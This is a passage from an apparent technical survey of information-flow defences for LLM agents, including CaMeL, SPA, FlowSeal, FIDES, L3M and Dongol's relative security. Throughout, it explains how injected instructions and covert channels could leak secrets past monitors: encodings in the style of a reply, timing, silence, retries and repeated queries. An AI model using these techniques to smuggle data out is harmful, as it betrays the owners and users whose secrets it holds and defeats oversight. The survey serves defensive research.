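CaMeL's score roughly halves with its checks on. The comparison is skewed in Randori's favor because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets its planner relabel untrusted data as trusted. When the planner couldn't do this, Randori's score with MiMo-v2.5 fell to 54.2%. The margins of error are also around 20 points either way, because there were only 16 different tasks. Better models may reduce the drop in performance, since FIDES did noticeably better with OpenAI's o1, which handled the hidden variables better than GPT-4o.

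The checks also make agents more expensive to run. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the CaMeL paper's report that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The CaMeL paper's results across AgentDojo were better than the banking figures above, with 77% of tasks completed compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

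Randori resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs. For about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the planner's program would never contain the tool the attacker needed, so the labels weren't needed to stop the attack. Both failures involved the same task, in which the owner asks the agent to pay a bill according to a text file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with another payment request. When the researchers removed the planner's ability to relabel data, the agent blocked this attack but could no longer complete the task with the original file.

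These runs test injected instructions, and none of the attacks asks the agent to hide a secret in style, for example by writing a payment reference whose initials spell a password. Randori's payment tool requires that the recipient be allowed to read the reference, which should stop such a message if the password is labelled correctly. But of the six tools that read data, the paper lists only the file reader as labelling what it returns, and that label marks the text as untrusted rather than secret. The test of FIDES also hid only untrusted data. The theorem is therefore much better evidence about covert leakage than the benchmark.

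The attacks were also fixed in advance. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested most defences of this kind the same way they tested earlier filters and specially trained models. Twelve of those earlier defences looked strong until attackers adapted to them, and most then failed more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues tried a hand-made adaptive attack on Progent, which uses fixed rules to restrict an agent's tool calls. The attack did no better than the standard ones, but this is only mildly reassuring because they used one small model and one attack template.

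### Planning only once, or asking a judge

Two systems from 2026 make different compromises. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planner writes a complete program in a language with six kinds of step. A checker then works out all the labels before any tool runs, giving both branches of a condition the condition's label. Variables set inside a branch disappear at its end, so nobody can write the trick with `high` and `skipped`.

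SPA also has no retry loop. If the checker rejects a program, the request fails and the planner receives no feedback. The rejection can't depend on the contents of the mailbox, because the agent hasn't opened it yet. A program that passes the check can still fail partway through, such as when a tool returns an error, and that failure might depend on a secret. Results that SPA saves for later requests keep their labels, so secrets from one request are still treated as secret in later ones.

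These strict checks reduced the share of AgentDojo's tasks that SPA completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, while the success rate of one standard attack fell to zero. Most of the loss came from rules against acting on untrusted data, not from rules about secrets. An owner who cares only about secrecy could drop the rules on untrusted data and might lose fewer tasks. Costa and colleagues note that a confidentiality check alone doesn't prevent an injection, but it still limits what the injected instruction can send out.

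FlowSeal, the defence by Shim and colleagues, keeps the agent more useful by using a model to allow exceptions. Software intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. If the agent has read private records and the recipient isn't already approved, a separate model compares the proposed message with those records and labels it "safe" or "blocked". This model never receives the stranger's conversation directly, so it is harder to manipulate.

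In one of Shim and colleagues' attacks, an outsider shares a page of true and false claims about someone and asks the agent to tidy it by deleting the false ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the outsider learns that the remaining claims are true. This attack extracted 75.6% of the private items from an agent with an elaborate protective instruction, and 2.3% from an agent with FlowSeal. The agent with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks.

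Shim and colleagues also prove that nothing derived from a private record reaches an unapproved recipient unless the judging model makes a mistake. That exception removes most of the guarantee for hidden messages. FlowSeal always calls the judge when it should, but the judge can miss an encoding, as any other text filter can.

### What the proofs take for granted

All of these guarantees depend on correct initial labels. If the mail tool marks the email about the alarm word as public, every later step will treat FERN as public, and the proof will still be valid. Narisetty and colleagues consider this initial labeling the least carefully specified part of such systems. An owner might paste a stranger's text into an instruction, and the system would trust it. They add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if its label was forgotten.

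The checks also have to cover every sink, meaning every route by which data can leave the system. Besides mail and web requests, there are less obvious ones. Opening an email may send its author a read receipt, and a shared log or calendar may be visible to outsiders. In LLMbda's theorem, tools and data are parts of the program, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would include interactions with real services.

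The proofs also do not cover timing. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the size of network packets. LLMbda's theorem compares how runs end, so two runs that send the same reply after one second and after ten seconds count as identical, although an agent could encode a digit in the delay.

LLMbda's proof also assumes that each reply from the model depends only on the conversation the program sent. A chat service that uses earlier conversations in its replies would break this assumption. The model could read the alarm word in a forked copy, and the service could bring the word back into the main conversation unlabeled after the program had discarded the copy.

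Finally, the theorem covers only a single run. An owner who starts a new run for each incoming email has, in effect, put an untracked loop around the agent, much like the one around CaMeL. If a stranger can make a run fail depending on one bit of the door code, the stranger can work out the whole code from which of fourteen emails get answered.

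## Letting out only a limited number of bits

Guests need to know whether a room is free on Friday, so the owner has to make an exception to noninterference for the booking calendar. Such an exception is called declassification, which is a deliberate, stated release of some information derived from a secret. The guesthouse's rule might be that anyone may learn whether a room is free on a night they name.

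The rule must specify exactly what may be released, because everything else must stay secret. Let δ(s) be the information that the owner releases about a secret s. Dongol defines an agent as disclosing at most δ if any two secrets with the same δ(s) lead to the same outputs given the same attacker input. For example, if a stranger asks about Friday, two calendars that both have a room free on Friday must produce the same reply, even if they differ on other nights. If δ(s) is the same for every secret, the owner releases nothing and the rule becomes noninterference.

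Such a rule is hard to enforce when the model answers in free text, because a model that is allowed to tell strangers about Friday can still encode the door code in the wording of its answer.

### Replies from a fixed list

The owner can take the choice of words away from the model. The owner writes N replies in advance, the model picks one by number, and ordinary software sends it. The guesthouse might use these four:

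1. Yes, we have a room that night.
2. Sorry, we are full that night.
3. Please phone the owner.
4. I can't help with that.

If the model can only choose among four fixed replies by number, each reply reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits about everything the model has read. One reply can therefore raise the chance of guessing the door code on the first try at most fourfold, from 0.01% to 0.04%. A stranger who asks for a poem whose word lengths follow the code gets one of the same four replies. The limit also holds for a hijacked model, since it can still only pick a number.

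A reply with a blank to fill in can let out more bits. For example, "The next free night is ___" can end in any of 365 dates, so the blank carries up to 8.5 bits.

The list must not depend on the secret. If a model that had read the code wrote the four replies and then picked one, the pick would carry only 2 bits, but the replies could spell out the code. Whoever writes the list must not know the secret, or at least must not be under the stranger's influence.

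*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime developed at Amazon, the software that runs agents and carries out their tool calls. In one design, a private agent holds the secrets but has no network access, and a public agent has network access but no secrets. The private agent sends the public agent a request of k bytes. The public agent does the research and returns N options, and the private agent replies with the number of one option. The private agent's two messages carry at most 8k + log₂ N bits in total.

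With 256 options, the final choice can leak at most 8 bits, but the opening request can leak far more. In a related example, the private agent asks a researcher to "Find recent advances in adaptive gradient methods". If the software pads such requests to 64 bytes, each can leak up to 512 bits, enough for five 16-character keys. Picking the topic from a public list of 256 would cut that limit to 8 bits.

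A fixed list doesn't make the answers correct. An injected instruction could still make the agent tell a guest that the house is full.

### How replies add up

If each reply is one of N possibilities, k replies can form Nᵏ sequences, so they leak at most k log₂ N bits. This is true even if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the last answer. At 8 bits per reply, leaking a full 128-bit key takes at least 16 replies. After ten replies, the attacker would still have at most a 1 in 2⁴⁸ chance, or about one in 280 trillion, of guessing the key on the first try. Two 8-bit replies, or 14 yes-or-no answers, can leak a four-digit code.

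A leakage budget limits the total number of bits that can leak. The software subtracts the bits each reply could leak and, when the budget runs out, sends everyone the same fixed answer. It should subtract the same amount whichever reply the model picks, because otherwise the moment when the budget runs out would reveal something about the picks. With a budget of 4 bits for the door code, a stranger's first guess succeeds at most 0.16% of the time, and three guesses at most 0.48%.

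The budget has to cover all strangers together, since one person can send a question from each of 14 email addresses. It also has to last as long as the secret does. Some monitors for outgoing messages use an allowance that refills at a set rate, but this eventually lets out any secret that stays the same. At one bit per day, the whole door code would leak in two weeks. An owner who changes the code can start a new budget, because the leaked bits are about the old code, but a patient can't change a medical diagnosis in the same way.

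Counting messages instead of bits gives much weaker protection. Dongol gives an example in which the monitor allows one message. A prompt injection makes the assistant use it to send a password-reset code, and the monitor then blocks the calendar that the assistant was meant to send.

The count of possible replies must include everything the stranger can observe. Silence is one more outcome, so a yes-or-no reply that might never arrive carries up to log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits. If the stranger can also see which minute of an hour the reply arrived in, there are 2 × 60 + 1 = 121 outcomes, which can carry up to 6.9 bits. Two such replies are enough to leak the door code. Retries can also leak bits, because whether an attempt failed can depend on the secret.

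Software can remove most of these extra outcomes by sending every reply at a fixed time and turning every failure into a standard answer. Eisenach and colleagues convert failures this way in a design where a quarantined model reads a web page and answers "yes", "no" or "unclear". The program changes any other output, including an error or a timeout, to "unclear". Their aim is to limit how much a malicious page can influence the agent that acts on the answer, but the same conversion would also limit how much information can leak out.

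Honest guests use up the budget too. At 1.6 bits per reply, a budget of 10 bits allows only six replies, and a guesthouse might receive that many enquiries in a morning. The software has to count even a truthful answer about Friday because it can't determine whether the model based its choice on the calendar or on the door code. If the model that answers enquiries never sees the code, its replies can't leak it and don't need to count against the budget. Budgets are therefore more practical for a long key that an agent occasionally needs to read than for a short code in the context of every conversation.

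### Limits in three designs

Metere limits tool calls at dispatch, the point where software checks a call and passes it on. Each agent skill, a package of instructions and scripts, comes with a list of the capabilities it may use, such as reading files or contacting websites. In typed dispatch, the function that passes calls on accepts only those whose capability is on the skill's list. A type checker verifies this in the software's own code.

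The check returns either one of the |D| capabilities on the list or a refusal, so it has |D| + 1 possible results. By the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. The result therefore carries at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits per call, even if an attacker controls the model.

That bound is correct for the capability's name, but the dispatcher also passes on the call's arguments without counting them. With 15 capabilities the bound is 4 bits per call, but if one of them sends email, a 50-character message of letters and spaces can carry 238 bits. For the bound to cover what a stranger receives, the owner would also have to restrict the arguments to fixed lists and count every combination. Metere also says that plain messages to the user fall outside the guarantee. If the user is the stranger, those messages are the main way secrets can leak.

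Eisenach and colleagues also count what an agent reads. For each kind of secret, such as payroll data, their design keeps two running totals: the bytes that have entered the agent and the bytes it has sent while holding that kind of secret. The leak is at most the smaller total. An agent that has read 64 secret bytes and then sends two requests of 50 bytes each has leaked at most 64 bytes, however it encoded them. Taking the smaller number separately for each request would give a looser limit of 50 + 50 = 100 bytes.

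The proof uses the data-processing inequality again, since the output depends on the secret only through what the agent has read. Eisenach and colleagues count secrets toward the limit when the agent reads them, because nobody can tell afterwards which parts of the output depend on them. For the same reason, every byte sent counts toward the limit for every kind of secret the agent holds.

An agent can't reset its totals by saving a secret to a file and reading it back later. The software records how much secret information went into the file and ties that record to a hash of the contents. If someone swaps the contents, the hash no longer matches, and the software treats the whole file as secret. Messages between agents carry a similar record.

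This limit is useful when an agent looks up one record in a large database. If it reads 64 bytes about one customer, it can't leak more than 64 bytes about the customers in the database, however much it writes. The limit doesn't protect the door code, because an agent that reads all four digits may leak all four. The output total can still help protect the code if the agent answers from a fixed list.

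The proof assumes that the software meters every route into and out of the agent. The length, number and timing of messages must also be fixed or counted. Data from outside that matches no labelling rule counts as secret by default, so forgetting a rule is safer than in a system that treats unlabelled data as public. But a rule that wrongly marks payroll data as public would still break the guarantee. L3M's implemented version does not yet include this design, so there are no tests of how quickly real work would use up a budget.

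In FIDES, Costa and colleagues use an answer's label to record its size, such as whether it is a Boolean (yes or no), a choice from a short list, or a string of any length. Constrained decoding, which lets a model generate only tokens that fit a given format, ensures that the quarantined model's answer has the right type. A policy can then let a Boolean through where it would block a string.

Costa and colleagues give an example of keeping untrusted instructions out. A planner needs to know whether any of three emails asks for a meeting. If the quarantined model can answer only yes or no, an attacker who wrote one of the emails has at most one bit of influence over the planner, so the policy can still let the planner create a calendar event. They also note that small answers are less useful for leaking secrets.

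But these labels don't track the total number of bits released. When FIDES combines two labels, it takes the smallest type that covers both, and for two Booleans that is again a Boolean. After 14 yes-or-no answers about the door code, each answer, and anything that combines them, would still be labeled a Boolean. An owner who makes this exception for secrets needs a separate counter for the bits released. The proof for FIDES also covers only explicit secrecy, so it sets no limit on what an outsider learns from the agent's choice of actions.

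Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the planner they evaluated because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it. Their results therefore give no evidence about how many more tasks the exception would allow or how much it would leak.

### When one bit does the damage

These limits cap the number of bits, whatever the bits are about. A model that may only answer yes or no about Friday could use "yes" to mean that the owner has a particular illness. The stranger has to know this code, but can propose it in the request.

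Schroeder de Witt objects that small leaks can do great harm. His argument assumes that the sender and receiver can both reason about consequences and know many of the same things about the world. Each can then work out which fact in a document would do the most damage, so they needn't use any of the channel's capacity to agree on it. The message only has to carry the value of that fact, which may take one bit.

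Schroeder de Witt is concerned that the sender decides what to keep according to the harm it will do. He accepts that the mechanism resembles compression, and one could argue that Lampson's problem already covered it by allowing every possible encoding. He concludes that a limit on capacity supports a claim about harm only if at least one of three conditions also holds. The table applies each condition separately to a random 128-bit key with a budget of 40 bits, and to a medical record with a single yes-or-no reply.

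| Condition | Random key, 40 bits | Medical record, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| The sender is not strategic | Fails if the stranger can steer the model, because the stranger then does the choosing | Fails for the same reason |
| The two sides have no shared way to single out a harmful fact | Fails, because the request can refer to the key | Fails, because both sides know what a diagnosis is |
| The capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact | Holds, because the whole key has 128 bits | Fails, because a yes-or-no diagnosis has at most 1 bit |

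The 40-bit budget protects the key as long as the key is the most harmful thing in the context.

For the medical record, even one bit is too much. If 1% of patients have the illness, the entropy of the diagnosis is only 0.08 bits, about a twelfth of what a yes-or-no reply can carry. A budget below that would leave almost no channel. Schroeder de Witt likewise says that, for such facts, the condition amounts to removing the channel.

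The first condition is easier to satisfy when no attacker is directing the model. If a model leaks by accident, as in the stories that hinted at a secret word, there is no particular reason to expect it to leak the most damaging fact in a record. It might still reveal the diagnosis, but an owner would be assessing the risk of an accident rather than an attack.

Ordinary limits also work when serious harm requires leaking many bits. If an agent holds 10,000 customers' addresses and the main danger is someone copying the list, a budget of 100 bits prevents nearly all of the damage. If one of those customers is hiding from a violent former partner, the same budget is far too large, because 100 bits are enough to reveal a single address.

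Schroeder de Witt's argument is conceptual, and he doesn't claim that the gap between leakage and harm is new. Researchers who measure information flow already weight leaks by what an attacker could gain. He says their models fix that gain in advance, while capable agents could find a damaging fact that the owner never considered. A stranger who sends a style request doesn't need a capable agent, because the request can name the fact.

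The owner can reduce this risk by having ordinary software compute the answer instead of a model. If booking software looks up Friday in the calendar and sends "yes" or "no", that bit can only be about Friday. A model that has never seen the calendar can work out which date the stranger meant and pass it to the software. This works only for questions that ordinary software can answer. If the stranger asked whether the owner's old letters mention a family name, a model would still have to read them and choose the answer.

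### Comparing the agent with one that ignores injections

Writing a release rule for every task takes work, and Dongol proposes a definition that doesn't need one. The definition compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks.

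If an attacker can tell two secrets apart through the real agent, there must be some input that would let the attacker tell them apart through the reference agent too. The two agents don't need to receive the same input.

Suppose the guesthouse agent's plan is to read an email and, if the sender asks about rooms, reply with a list of free nights. A stranger's email contains an injected instruction to send that list, and the agent obeys. The agent is still relatively secure, because the stranger could have got the same list by asking about rooms. If the instruction also makes it send the door code, it is no longer relatively secure, because no email makes the reference agent reveal the code.

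Dongol proves that a bound on what the reference agent discloses also holds for any relatively secure agent. If the plan, run without interference, releases only the free nights, then injections can't make such an agent release anything else. An owner can therefore check the plan on its own and deal with injections separately.

Dongol points out a serious gap in the basic definition. Suppose the plan lets a guest send one guess at the door code and tells them whether it is right. For any two codes, some guess gets different answers. The agent therefore still counts as secure under the definition even if an injection makes it send the whole code. The answer to one guess reveals about 0.0015 bits on average, while the injection reveals 13.3.

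A stricter version, uniform relative security, closes this gap. It requires a fixed rule, independent of the secret, that turns each attacker input into an input for the reference agent. In the example, this means the guess must be fixed in advance. The reference agent then gives the same answer for nearly all codes, while the injected agent reveals the real code, so the agent fails the stricter definition.

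Dongol's main theorem is about a monitor that, when the agent first reads untrusted content, permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. Dongol proves that the agent is then relatively secure, whatever its plan is. The proof was checked in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

The proof matches each run of the agent with a run of the reference agent that has the same secrets and the same input. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, it has no injected instructions. After that, the monitor silently refuses every injected call, and the reference agent waits during that step. All other steps are the same in both runs, so the attacker sees the same messages in the same order. This matching also proves the uniform version.

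The monitor has to act by the agent's first read of untrusted content. If an agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up its mail tool, an injection in the email can make it send the secret before the tool is gone. Giving up the tool between the two reads isn't enough, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session in its memory.

This protection would stop the guesthouse agent from doing its job. The agent has to read a stranger's email to answer it, and an instruction in that email could make the agent call the mail tool, so the monitor would revoke the tool before the agent could reply. The definition doesn't account for this failure, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't reply either. As Dongol notes, a monitor that blocks every call is trivially secure, so an owner has to measure usefulness separately.

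The theorem also has narrower conditions than "whatever its plan is" might suggest:

- The agent needs a plan that somebody fixed before it read untrusted content. Most agents choose each step as they go and have no such plan to compare against.
- Each injected instruction makes a single tool call, and the moment when the model obeys can't depend on a secret.
- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The comparison also leaves out pairs of runs that send different numbers of messages, although a real recipient could notice an extra one.
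- The result doesn't say how many bits the plan itself releases.

For covert leakage, the most important gap is in the text of the reply. In the theorem's model of an agent, an injection can add a tool call but can't change what the model writes when the plan asks it for a reply. The stranger's request for a poem does change that text, and the email that carries the code is one the plan meant to send.

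Dongol examines this kind of leak in a separate model, where a quarantined LLM reads the user's private notes and the attacker's email and then drafts a reply. An injection makes the LLM quote the notes in its draft, which the plan then sends. The agent isn't relatively secure, so the definition identifies the leak. Labels like those in CaMeL prevent it, but only by blocking every reply the LLM wrote after reading the notes, including harmless ones.

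Another of Dongol's examples shows how this definition differs from a leakage budget. The plan asks the quarantined model a question and sends the attacker 1 or 0, depending on the answer. Both values are public, so the label check allows them. An injected instruction makes the model base its answer on the notes, and the attacker learns one bit about them. A leakage budget would allow the reply and count that one bit against the limit. The agent still fails Dongol's test because, without the injected instruction, the answer would have depended only on the email.
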